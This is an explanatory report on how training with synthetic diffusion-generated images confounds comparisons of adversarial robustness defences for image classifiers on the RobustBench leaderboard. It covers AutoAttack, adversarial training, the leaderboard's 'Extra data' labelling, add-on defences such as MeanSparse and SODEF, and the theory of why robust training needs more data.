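# How synthetic training data affects fair comparison of adversarial robustness defences

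## Robust accuracy, adversarial training and synthetic images

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to mislead it. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "truck". An ordinary classifier has almost no adversarial robustness. On the most studied benchmark, a network with ordinary training labels 94.78% of the test images correctly, but an attacker who may shift each pixel value by about 3% of its range can reduce that figure to zero. Researchers have proposed many defences. Some change the training procedure, some change the training data, and others, called architectural defences, change the network's structure (its depth, width, building blocks or activation functions).

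Researchers mostly compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up to test every model with one standard set of attacks. It ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack.

Two rows of RobustBench's table for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, show why the ranking is hard to read. In April 2026 a PreActResNet-18, a small 18-layer network, ranked 37th with a robust accuracy of 58.50%, ten places above a WideResNet-70-16, a far larger network, with 57.14%. The small network comes from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), which trained it using 100 million synthetic images, meaning images sampled from a generative model. The large one comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded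 Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), which trained it only on CIFAR-10's own photographs. Without synthetic images the small network reaches 50.64%, and with 100 million of them the large network reaches 66.10%. The large network therefore has the higher robust accuracy when both train on the same kind of data, and it ranks lower in the table because they did not. The rows also differ in training time, with 2,000 epochs for the small network and 200 for the large one, where an epoch is a pass through as many images as the original training set holds.

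### Adversarial examples and threat models

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). One percentage point of accuracy is therefore 100 test images, and the gap between the two rows above is 136 images. Chance variation between training runs would usually produce a smaller gap. When Gowal and colleagues trained one mid-sized network ten times without synthetic images, the robust accuracies had a spread of 0.39 points around their mean.

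A classifier receives each of these images as a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. It computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example for an image $x$ with true class $y$ is an altered image $x+\delta$ that the classifier assigns to a class other than $y$, where the alteration $\delta$ comes from a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes, called the threat model. Researchers choose $\Delta$ to be small enough that a person would still give the altered image its original label.

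Two threat models account for nearly all the results on CIFAR-10:

- Under ℓ∞ with limit 8/255, the attacker may move every one of the 3,072 values, each by at most 8/255. On the usual scale of 0 to 255 that is eight steps of brightness.
- Under ℓ2 with limit 0.5 (many papers write 128/255, which is nearly the same), the square root of the sum of all squared changes may not exceed the limit. The attacker can spend the whole allowance on one value and move it by half its range, or spread it over all 3,072 and move each by little more than 2/255.

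For ImageNet, whose images are much larger, RobustBench lowers the ℓ∞ limit to 4/255. Scores under different threat models are not directly comparable because the limits differ in kind. Without synthetic images, a WideResNet-70-16 reaches 57.14% under ℓ∞ and 74.50% when trained and tested under ℓ2. In both cases the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to such small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a real attacker need not respect either limit.

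### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy has a strict definition. An image counts as correct only if the classifier gives the right class for every perturbation in $\Delta$. Nobody can check them all, and the exact computation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. What researchers do in practice is attack each image and count the ones that survive. A successful attack proves that the image is not robust. A failed attack proves very little, because a better attack might have succeeded. The count of survivors is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes it a loose one. (Certified defences work from the other side: they come with a proof that no permitted change can alter the answer, and so give a lower bound, usually a much more pessimistic one.)

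The overestimate can be large enough to reorder a leaderboard. In one experiment by Gowal and colleagues in 2020, a WideResNet-70-16 correctly classified 71.08% of the test images under a common 20-step attack and 60.63% under a stronger suite. The first figure would have placed it fourth in the April 2026 table. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that such overestimates were the norm. They re-tested 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them, including adversarial interpolation training, which fell from 68.7% to 36.45%.

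Croce and Hein traced many of these failures to attacks that used a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Attacks with a fixed step size often stall. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss, can vanish when a network is very confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. On one published model, dividing all of the network's scores by a constant made the attack work much better, even though this changes none of the network's decisions.

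Their remedy is AutoAttack, the test that RobustBench uses. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. APGD with cross-entropy climbs the loss by gradient steps for 100 iterations. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress slows, restarting from the best point so far.
2. APGD with the "difference of logits ratio" loss does the same with a quantity that does not change when someone rescales the network's scores. It aims in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
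3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses into a wrong class, again trying nine targets.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The variety matters because a single attack can fail completely. One model in the survey classified 89.48% of the test images correctly under the first attack and none under the second. FAB did not lower another model's accuracy, while Square Attack reduced it from 79.28% to 20.44%.

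Accuracy under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If another attack reduces a network's accuracy further, RobustBench records the lower number. It therefore lists the two networks in the opening example at 58.50% and 57.14%, although AutoAttack alone gave 58.63% and 57.20%.

### Adversarial training

Nearly every model high on the leaderboard comes from adversarial training, which means training on images under attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights, $L$ for its loss on one image, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that images and labels come from. The aim is

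$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss most. The trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change, which is the outer minimization.

An exact answer to the inner problem is out of reach, so training uses an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation inside the permitted set. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each of the 3,072 values the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. It moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge. In symbols, one round is

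$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{\Delta}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big).$$

Gowal and colleagues used ten rounds with $\alpha$ = 2/255. After the last round, the trainer updates the weights on the altered images exactly as in ordinary training. Each update needs ten extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly ten times as much compute. This is one reason so few groups have the resources to retrain every competing defence under equal conditions.

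At the time, it was an open question whether PGD approximated the worst case well enough. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggested that gradient methods were unlikely to find a much worse perturbation. This has held up fairly well, as they reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the RobustBench entry for their method is 44.04%.

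TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, adds a second term to the loss on the unaltered image. This term is $\beta$ times the largest difference an attack can produce between the network's predictions on the unaltered and altered images. Raising $\beta$ normally increases robust accuracy but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

Mądry and colleagues also noticed that a network needs much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify clean images. Consistent with this, the leaderboard is full of very large WideResNets, which are residual networks with extra channels in every layer. Each block in a residual network adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks trainable. In the notation of *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), WRN-n-k has n convolutional layers and k times the base width, and the number of parameters grows with the square of k. WideResNet-28-10,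 the usual choice for experiments, has 36 million parameters, and WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million. On the same hardware and schedule, Gowal and colleagues needed 22 minutes to train their 18-layer network, two and a half hours for WideResNet-28-10 and six hours for WideResNet-70-16.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that longer adversarial training on a small dataset can reduce robust accuracy, whereas longer training seldom hurts in ordinary deep learning. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cuts the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Meanwhile, the robust loss on the training images kept falling, because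 the network was learning to resist attacks on the particular images it had seen. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they also found it on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a dataset of house numbers, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

To fix this, they recommend early stopping, which means saving the network at intervals and keeping the version with the best robust accuracy. Neither explicit regularisation nor hand-designed augmentation, such as blanking out part of an image or blending two images, did better than early stopping.

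TRADES had seemed a substantial advance over plain adversarial training, with a robust error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues got 43.2% from the plain method by stopping training at the right moment, and when they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements to the algorithm. This slightly overstates the case, because TRADES kept a lead of about one point in robust accuracy, 51.91% against 50.80%, when Gowal and colleagues applied early stopping to both methods. Gowal and colleagues also chose the stopping point using 1,024 held-out images, whereas Rice and colleagues used the test set for this comparison, which slightly inflates the result. Even so, most of the apparent difference in method was a difference in training schedule, and differences in data can mislead in the same way.

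### The recipe for synthetic images

Robust overfitting has no settled explanation, but many researchers believe that 50,000 images are too few for adversarial training. The first remedy was outside data, meaning real images from outside the benchmark's training set. For CIFAR-10, these came mostly from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. The collection's owners later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues asked whether training could make better use of the original 50,000 images. Their method has three steps.

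1. Train two models on the original training images and nothing else: a generator, which learns to produce new images of the same kind, and an ordinary, non-robust classifier.
2. Sample a large number of images from the generator, and let the ordinary classifier label them.
3. Train the robust model adversarially on a fixed mixture of original and synthetic images.

Training the robust model minimises $\alpha$ times the adversarial loss on original images plus $1-\alpha$ times the adversarial loss on synthetic ones, where $\alpha$ is unrelated to the step size in PGD. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives plain adversarial training, and $\alpha=0$ uses synthetic images alone. The labels in the second step need not be perfect. The classifier that supplied them was right on 95.68% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so the robust model was presumably trained on some mislabelled synthetic images.

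The generator was a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept most of the procedure but replaced the generator with a newer diffusion model, EDM. Their model is class-conditional, meaning that it generates images of a requested class, such as frogs, and that class serves as the label. For their smaller runs, they generated five million images and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier scored highest in each class. Many of the strongest RobustBench entries now use some version of this method, and the leaderboard does not count such synthetic images as extra data.

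Wang and colleagues fix the length of an epoch at 50,000 images, regardless of how many synthetic images they have. The computation per epoch therefore stays the same, and for that reason they describe the comparison with models trained without synthetic images as fair. With one million synthetic images, each epoch draws 15,000 images from the original set and 35,000 from the synthetic set. With more than a million, they lower the original share to 20%. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the same 30-to-70 split of original to synthetic images works best for certified defences.

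The comparison is fair per epoch, but a large supply of fresh images makes it worthwhile to train for more epochs. Their best network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million synthetic images, trained for 2,000 epochs. It was trained on each original photograph about 400 times and on each synthetic image fewer than twice on average. The 2020 network of the same design, without synthetic images, trained for a tenth as long, and early stopping means that a longer run would probably not have helped it. A comparison of the two networks therefore reflects differences in both data and computing budget.

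Generators differ in quality, and the usual measure of it is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. One passes real and generated images through Inception, an existing image classifier, and records its internal features for each image. One then fits a Gaussian distribution to each of the two sets of features and computes the distance between them:

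$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_r - m_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the features, for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. Lower means closer to real. On CIFAR-10 the diffusion model of 2021 scores a little over 3 and EDM about 1.8, while blurry samples from a simple Gaussian model of the pixels score 118.

FID is only a rough guide to how useful the images will be for training. StyleGAN2, a different type of generator, had a better FID than the 2021 diffusion model (2.57 against 3.15), but its images produced less robust classifiers. Wang and colleagues, like most researchers, also compute FID against the training images, so a generator that only copied those images would score close to zero but add nothing to them.

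## What the RobustBench leaderboard shows and how it labels data

RobustBench standardises the attack on a model and leaves the training almost entirely to the people who submit it. A team needs a public paper that describes its method, and it must share the trained weights with the organisers, though not necessarily with anyone else. Croce and colleagues also restrict the kind of model they accept:

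- The gradient of the model's output with respect to the image must in general not be zero, because the most effective attacks follow that gradient.
- The model must contain no randomness, so that the same image always gets the same answer.
- The model must not solve an optimisation problem while it classifies, since an attacker then has great difficulty computing gradients through it.

Defences that break these conditions often make the standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust. No condition concerns the training images, the number of epochs or the computing budget.

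The organisers run AutoAttack on each model themselves, and the measurement is repeatable. When they attacked one WideResNet-28-10 with four different random seeds, it scored 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points. Retraining a network moves its score more, by a few tenths of a point. Each network's score is therefore precise, but the networks differ in many respects at once.

### The CIFAR-10 table in April 2026

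On 2 April 2026, the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 had 99 rows, including one for an undefended network. On 22 May, the list of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues publish with their software had the same top ten models as the table. The counts below group the 99 rows by training data. A defence added to an already trained model counts under that model's training data.

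| Training data | Entries | Best robust accuracy | Rank of the best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 26 | 73.71% | 1 | 64.0% |
| Outside data or pre-training on ImageNet | 22 | 66.56% | 11 | 59.9% |
| Neither | 51 | 58.09% | 38 | 50.7% |

Every model in the top ten was trained on between 20 million and 300 million synthetic images. The models in first and third place come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which used 300 million. The highest-ranked model with neither synthetic images nor outside data is a WideResNet-34-20 in 38th place, more than 15 points below the top model. Every model from rank 61 down used only the benchmark's own training images. The lowest-ranked model with synthetic images, a ResNet-18, reaches 55.54%.

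Part of the gap between the groups comes from the age of the models. Most models from 2018 to 2020 had no added data, and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of several to almost zero, which pulls down that group's median. Age affects the best scores less. Among entries dated October 2020 or earlier, the best model without added data is a WideResNet-70-16, which scores 57.14%. The best such model in 2026 comes from a 2024 paper and scores 58.09%, which means it classifies 95 more test images correctly under attack. Over the same period, the highest score with or without added data rose from 65.87% to 73.71%. Nearly all the visible progress since 2020 has come with added data, though researchers may have stopped putting their best ideas and largest budgets into training without it.

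This is an observational record, and nobody assigned training sets to networks at random. The team with 300 million synthetic images also trained a WideResNet-94-16, one of the largest networks in the table. An obvious remedy is to hold the network fixed and look only at the data. For the four designs with entries of all three kinds, the best scores are these:

| Network | Neither | Outside data | Synthetic images |
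|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual networks | 52.48% | 57.67% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.64% | 62.76% | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 58.04% | 62.83% | 60.27% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.61% | 66.56% | 70.69% |

The best score is higher with added data for all four networks, which is some evidence that the pattern does not come from network size alone. The sizes of the gaps are much less trustworthy because they depend heavily on which models people happened to submit. WideResNet-28-10 appears to gain 31 points from synthetic images, but its score without added data belongs to a 2019 method, and the table has no good modern WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone. For WideResNet-34-10, synthetic images appear to be worse than outside data, but the only entry that uses them predates the generator behind the 67.73% and 70.69% models.

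### The "Extra data" column

The table's "Extra data" column contains a tick or a cross. Croce and colleagues explain that they highlight extra data "since it gives a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy". Models that used outside images or were pre-trained on ImageNet get a tick. A model trained on synthetic images normally gets a cross, as does a model that used only CIFAR-10. The number of synthetic images appears only in a note under the paper's title, where the organisers also mention details such as compressed networks or a slightly different attack limit.

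Filtering the table for models without extra data leaves 73 rows, and the models in the first 19 all used synthetic images.

The organisers do not apply the rule consistently. Four models in the top ten have a tick even though, according to the notes, their robustness comes from synthetic images. These are two versions of MeanSparse, MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing, all defences added to models that were already trained. The top-ranked network has a cross, but MeanSparse applied to that same network without further training has a tick. For MixedNUTS and Adaptive Smoothing, the tick may refer to the second, non-robust classifier each includes, but there is no explanation in the notes.

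Leaving synthetic images unmarked did little harm when the convention was new, because real images gave better results. In an early version of the table, whose top three rows appear in Croce and colleagues' paper, two models with outside data led at 66.56% and 65.87%. A model with one million synthetic images followed at 64.58%, and it already had a cross, meaning no extra data. The best model with synthetic images now leads the best with outside data by more than seven percentage points.

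There is still a reasonable case for the rule. Researchers usually train the generator only on the benchmark's 50,000 training images, so a model trained on its output uses no photographs that its competitors lack. Anyone with the same images and enough computing power could repeat the procedure, whereas most of the outside data comes from a collection that its owners no longer distribute. RobustBench also gives no tick for flipping, cropping or CutMix, which make new training images from old ones too. Many researchers regard a generator as a learned form of augmentation. On this view, it would be arbitrary to tick images from a diffusion model but not those from CutMix.

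The main objection to marking synthetic data with a cross comes from the organisers' own reasoning. They mark extra data because it gives models an advantage, and by that standard synthetic images should get a tick, since the best models using them now outscore every model that uses outside data. Scale also matters, because a set of 300 million images is 6,000 times the size of the original training set and costs money to generate. Pan, Tang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that the growing dominance of models trained on such large sets raises questions about the reported gains. A cross is also accurate only if the generator was never trained on outside images.

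The rule is therefore a defensible way to tell whether training used real images from elsewhere. It is a poor guide for comparing architectures because two rows with the same mark can differ by hundreds of millions of training images. Several researchers have proposed other rules for benchmark tables.

### How data and architecture become confounded

The problem can be stated exactly. Take an old network ($a=0$) and a new one ($a=1$), and train each without synthetic images ($d=0$) and with them ($d=1$). Everything else stays the same. The robust accuracy $R$ of the four resulting models is

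$$R(a,d) = r + aA + dD + ad\,I.$$

Here $r$ is the old network's score without synthetic images. The architecture effect $A$ is the change in score from switching to the new network without synthetic images, and the data effect $D$ is the change from adding synthetic images to the old network's training data. The interaction $I$ is how much more the new network gains from synthetic images than the old one does, so it is negative if the new network gains less. Four scores determine the four unknowns, so the equation holds without any assumption about how networks behave.

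Suppose now that a leaderboard lists the new network without synthetic images and the old one with them. The difference between the rows is

$$R(0,1) - R(1,0) = D - A,$$

which is one equation with two unknowns. Adding ten points to both effects would leave the difference unchanged, so the new architecture could be worthless or excellent. If the table instead lists the new network with synthetic images and the old one without, the difference is $A + D + I$, and a reader could easily credit the architecture with all three. A matched comparison removes $D$. It yields $A$ when neither network has synthetic images and $A + I$ when both do. These are different quantities, and an architecture that helps on 50,000 images need not help on 50 million.

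The small and large networks at the start of the report show why the missing scores matter. Here the 18-layer network is the old one and WideResNet-70-16 is the new one. They reach 50.64% and 57.14% without synthetic images, and 58.50% and 66.10% with 100 million. This gives $A$ = 6.50, $D$ = 7.86 and $I$ = 1.10. The two leaderboard rows, for the small network with synthetic images and the large one without, give only $D - A$ = 1.36, with the small network ahead. The April table contains three of the four scores but not the 50.64%, so readers could not have calculated the separate effects from it. Even with all four scores, the estimates are rough. The models with synthetic images trained for longer, so $D$ includes some effect of the training schedule. The interaction $I$ also combines the chance variation of four training runs. If each run's score has a standard deviation of about 0.39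 points, the standard deviation of $I$ is about 0.78, so 1.10 is not clearly different from zero.

The same problem affects real architectural defences. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives WideResNet-28-10 a new activation function, PSSiLU, whose shape the network adjusts during training. This network, trained with about six million synthetic images, ranks 26th with 61.55%. A WideResNet-28-10 without PSSiLU, trained with 100 million synthetic images, ranks 19th with 63.38%. Another network without PSSiLU but with the same architecture, trained with one million, ranks 29th with 60.73%. PSSiLU therefore looks 1.83 points worse than the usual design in the first comparison and 0.82 points better in the second. Neither difference measures the effect of the activation function alone, because the amount of synthetic data also differs.

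### A matched pair

The models in ninth and tenth place make a much better comparison, because both are WideResNet-28-10s trained with 20 million synthetic images from the diffusion model EDM. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2023) changed the loss function. Its model reaches 67.73% robust accuracy, against 67.31% for the model of Wang and colleagues.

The change concerns the second term of the TRADES loss, which compares the network's predictions on the original and the altered image by their Kullback-Leibler divergence. For predicted probabilities $s_m$ on the original image and $s_n$ on the altered one, it is

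$$\sum_{j} s_m^j \log \frac{s_m^j}{s_n^j},$$

where $j$ runs over the classes. Cui and colleagues prove that this loss produces the same gradients as the sum of two simpler terms. The first is a weighted squared error. It takes the difference between the scores of every pair of classes, once for each image, and penalises disagreement between the two images. The weight for a pair of classes is the product of their predicted probabilities. The second term is a cross-entropy that uses the prediction on the original image as the target.

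In this form, the squared error adjusts only the scores of the original image, and the cross-entropy adjusts only those of the altered one. Cui and colleagues change the squared error so that it adjusts both. They also add information about each class as a whole to the squared error's weights, because weights based only on an image that the network misclassifies would be misleading.

Both models use the same network and the same number and source of synthetic images, so none of these explains the 0.42-point difference between their scores. The difference may still be due to chance. If each score varies by 0.39 points from one training run to the next, the difference between two scores varies by about 0.55 points, which is more than the difference observed. Testing this would require training both models several times.

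A second comparison, on CIFAR-100, also favours the new loss. With the same network and 50 million synthetic images each, the model trained with the new loss has 39.18% robust accuracy and the model of Wang and colleagues has 38.77%. A small part of that gap comes from a difference in testing. An additional attack called MALT lowered the Wang model's score from 38.83%, and RobustBench reports no such test for the other model. Under AutoAttack alone, the difference is 0.35 points. The new loss probably helps a little, but the two comparisons cannot establish by how much.

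Cui and colleagues also tested their loss without synthetic images, on a WideResNet-34-10. That model reaches 57.09% on CIFAR-10 and is in 49th place, 40 places below their model trained with synthetic images. It is slightly deeper and has the same width, so its architecture can hardly explain a drop of more than ten points. Cui and colleagues' comparison with earlier methods on CIFAR-100 uses three colours to separate models trained with only cropping and flipping, models trained with CutMix or AutoAugment (a set of image transformations chosen by an automated search), and models trained with synthetic images. Unlike the "Extra data" column, the colours let a reader see at once which methods to compare.

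### Defences added to finished models

Several high-ranking teams added a component to an existing robust network instead of training a new one. The add-on inherits the base model's training data, so whoever trained the base deserves most of the credit for a high rank. The fair test is whether the add-on improves on the base. This comparison is ideally matched in one respect, because the data, training schedule and usually the weights are the same. However, the result can still be wrong if the attack used to test robustness is flawed.

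RobustBench invites researchers to submit attacks stronger than AutoAttack. For the add-ons below, such attacks produced lower scores that either changed the conclusion or confirmed a drawback.

| Defence and base model | AutoAttack | Lowest known score | Base model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
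| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| SODEF on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| MixedNUTS with WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 41.91% | 41.80% | 42.66% |

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from the idea that small variations in a network's internal features carry little information about the image but give an attacker room to work. They freeze a trained network and insert a new operation before its activation functions. For each channel, they pass the training images through the network once and record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its values. From then on, the operation replaces any value $v$ close to the mean by the mean itself:

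$$v \mapsto \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |v-\mu| \le t\sigma,\\ v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

MeanSparse sets its threshold $t$ by trying several values and keeping one that raises robust accuracy while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. On the large CIFAR-10 networks, values between 0.2 and 0.25 worked best. The pass over the training images takes 95 seconds for a WideResNet-70-16, not counting the search for a threshold. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28% and also set records on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

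The operation is flat near the mean, so a small change in $v$ there does not affect the output. The gradient through it is therefore zero, which gives a gradient attack no guidance. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two checks, both on a ResNet-18. The first is Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Accuracy under it rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with $t=0.2$, so zero gradients do not fully explain the gain. The second is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. It penalises changes to the features that the operation would block, which pushes the attack towards the other features. It lowered robust accuracy from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the base model's 51.56%.

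These checks turned out to be too weak. RobustBench's lower scores come from an older technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network forward unchanged but replaces the flat operation with a differentiable substitute when computing gradients. Combined with AutoAttack's gradient attacks, BPDA lowered the MeanSparse models' scores by 2.2 to 3.1 points, leaving all three below their base models. The base models do not contain the flat operation, so they do not need the substitute. The comparison is therefore fairly even, and it shows no sign that MeanSparse improves robustness.

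This also casts doubt on one of Amini and colleagues' conclusions about architecture. They point out that a WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse reached 71.41%, above the 71.07% of the more complex RaWideResNet-70-16 without it. The difference is 0.34 points, and the stronger attack lowered the accuracy of their other models by far more than that.

The robust accuracy of SODEF, from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), fell by even more. SODEF adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The solution is meant to settle at a stable point, so that small disturbances in the input die away. AutoAttack measured 71.28%, nearly five points above the base model, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with outside data. Adversarial images computed against the base model, together with AutoAttack, lowered SODEF's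 robust accuracy to 64.20%, which showed that the block had mostly made adversarial images harder to find.

AutoAttack has a built-in warning for cases of this kind, which appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. An attack without gradients should not normally do better. In the table, RobustBench marks the AutoAttack result of only two of the 99 models as potentially unreliable. SODEF is one of them, but neither MeanSparse model is. The robust accuracy of a model without a warning can still be two or three points lower than its AutoAttack result, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring ranks.

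MixedNUTS held up much better, largely because its authors promised less. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, wanted to recover the clean accuracy that robust models lose. They average the predictions of a standard classifier, which is accurate but easy to attack, with those of a robust one. Let $w$, at least one half, be the weight of the robust classifier. In the worst case an attacker makes the standard classifier put its entire vote, $1-w$, on one wrong class. The correct class still wins if

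$$p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{wrong}} > \frac{1-w}{w},$$

where both probabilities come from the robust classifier. With $w$ = 2/3, for instance, the robust classifier needs a lead of 0.5. Robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS exaggerates this tendency with a transformation that has three adjustable numbers, so that the robust classifier dominates when it is confident and gives way when it is not.

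Almost all the robustness of MixedNUTS comes from its robust component, and Bai and colleagues call the method an "add-on". On CIFAR-100, that component is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. Mixing raised clean accuracy from 75.22% to 83.08% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points. The robust figure includes an attack that Bai and colleagues designed against their own method, which lowered the AutoAttack score by only 0.11 points. This is a useful trade for someone who cares about clean accuracy, but the method's sixth place on CIFAR-10, with 69.71%, still depends on 50 million synthetic images. A new architecture ranked below it could well be the better robust network.

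### CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. Its RobustBench table had 38 rows on 3 April 2026. Thirteen models used synthetic images, and the best scored 42.66%. Six used outside data or pre-training, and the best of those scored 36.88%. The other 19 used none of these, and the highest-ranked was 13th with 32.52%. The groups rank in the same order as on CIFAR-10, and the top six models all used synthetic images.

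WideResNet-70-16 appears with every kind of data. It reaches 30.03% without any addition, 34.64% with one million synthetic images, 36.88% with outside data and 42.66% with 50 million synthetic images from the newer generator. These results span 12.6 points for one architecture, although training methods also improved over those years. By comparison, the three networks in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), each trained with one million synthetic images, range from 28.50% for an 18-layer network to 34.64% for the WideResNet-70-16, a difference of 6.1 points between networks of very different sizes.

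Synthetic images do not guarantee a better rank. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with one million of them has a robust accuracy of 31.15%, while Cui and colleagues reached 31.91% with the same network and no synthetic images, and 32.52% when they added AutoAugment. The first model also used a different loss function from the other two, so these results cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the training method.

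## Theory of why robust training needs more data

Leaderboard entries trained on more images tend to score higher, but the rankings alone don't show why. The usual explanation is statistical. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that in a simple model with two classes, a classifier needs many more training examples to resist attacks than to be accurate on ordinary inputs. Researchers have since studied in theory whether the extra examples need labels and whether they must be real.

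### The Gaussian model

In this model an "image" is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. An unknown vector $\theta$ of length $\sqrt d$ describes the typical image of class $+1$, and $-\theta$ describes the other class. Each entry of $\theta$ therefore has a typical size of 1. To draw an example, one picks $y$ by a fair coin toss and adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry:

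$$x = y\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

A good way to learn a classifier from $n$ labelled examples is to multiply each example by its label and average the results, $w = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$. The predicted label is then the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$. Each weight in $w$ equals the corresponding entry of the true $\theta$ plus an error of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

Schmidt and colleagues allow the noise $\sigma$ to be up to a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. A single entry then carries almost no information about the class when $d$ is large, but the sum over all entries is reliable. They prove that one labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%.

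An attacker who may move every entry by $\varepsilon$ can lower the score of the correct class by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert w\rVert_1$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, robust accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2}\right),$$

and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives ordinary accuracy. Errors in the weights do far more damage under attack. Ordinarily they mostly cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of entries. The attacker, however, picks a direction for each entry separately, so every error that enlarges a weight gives the attacker more leverage.

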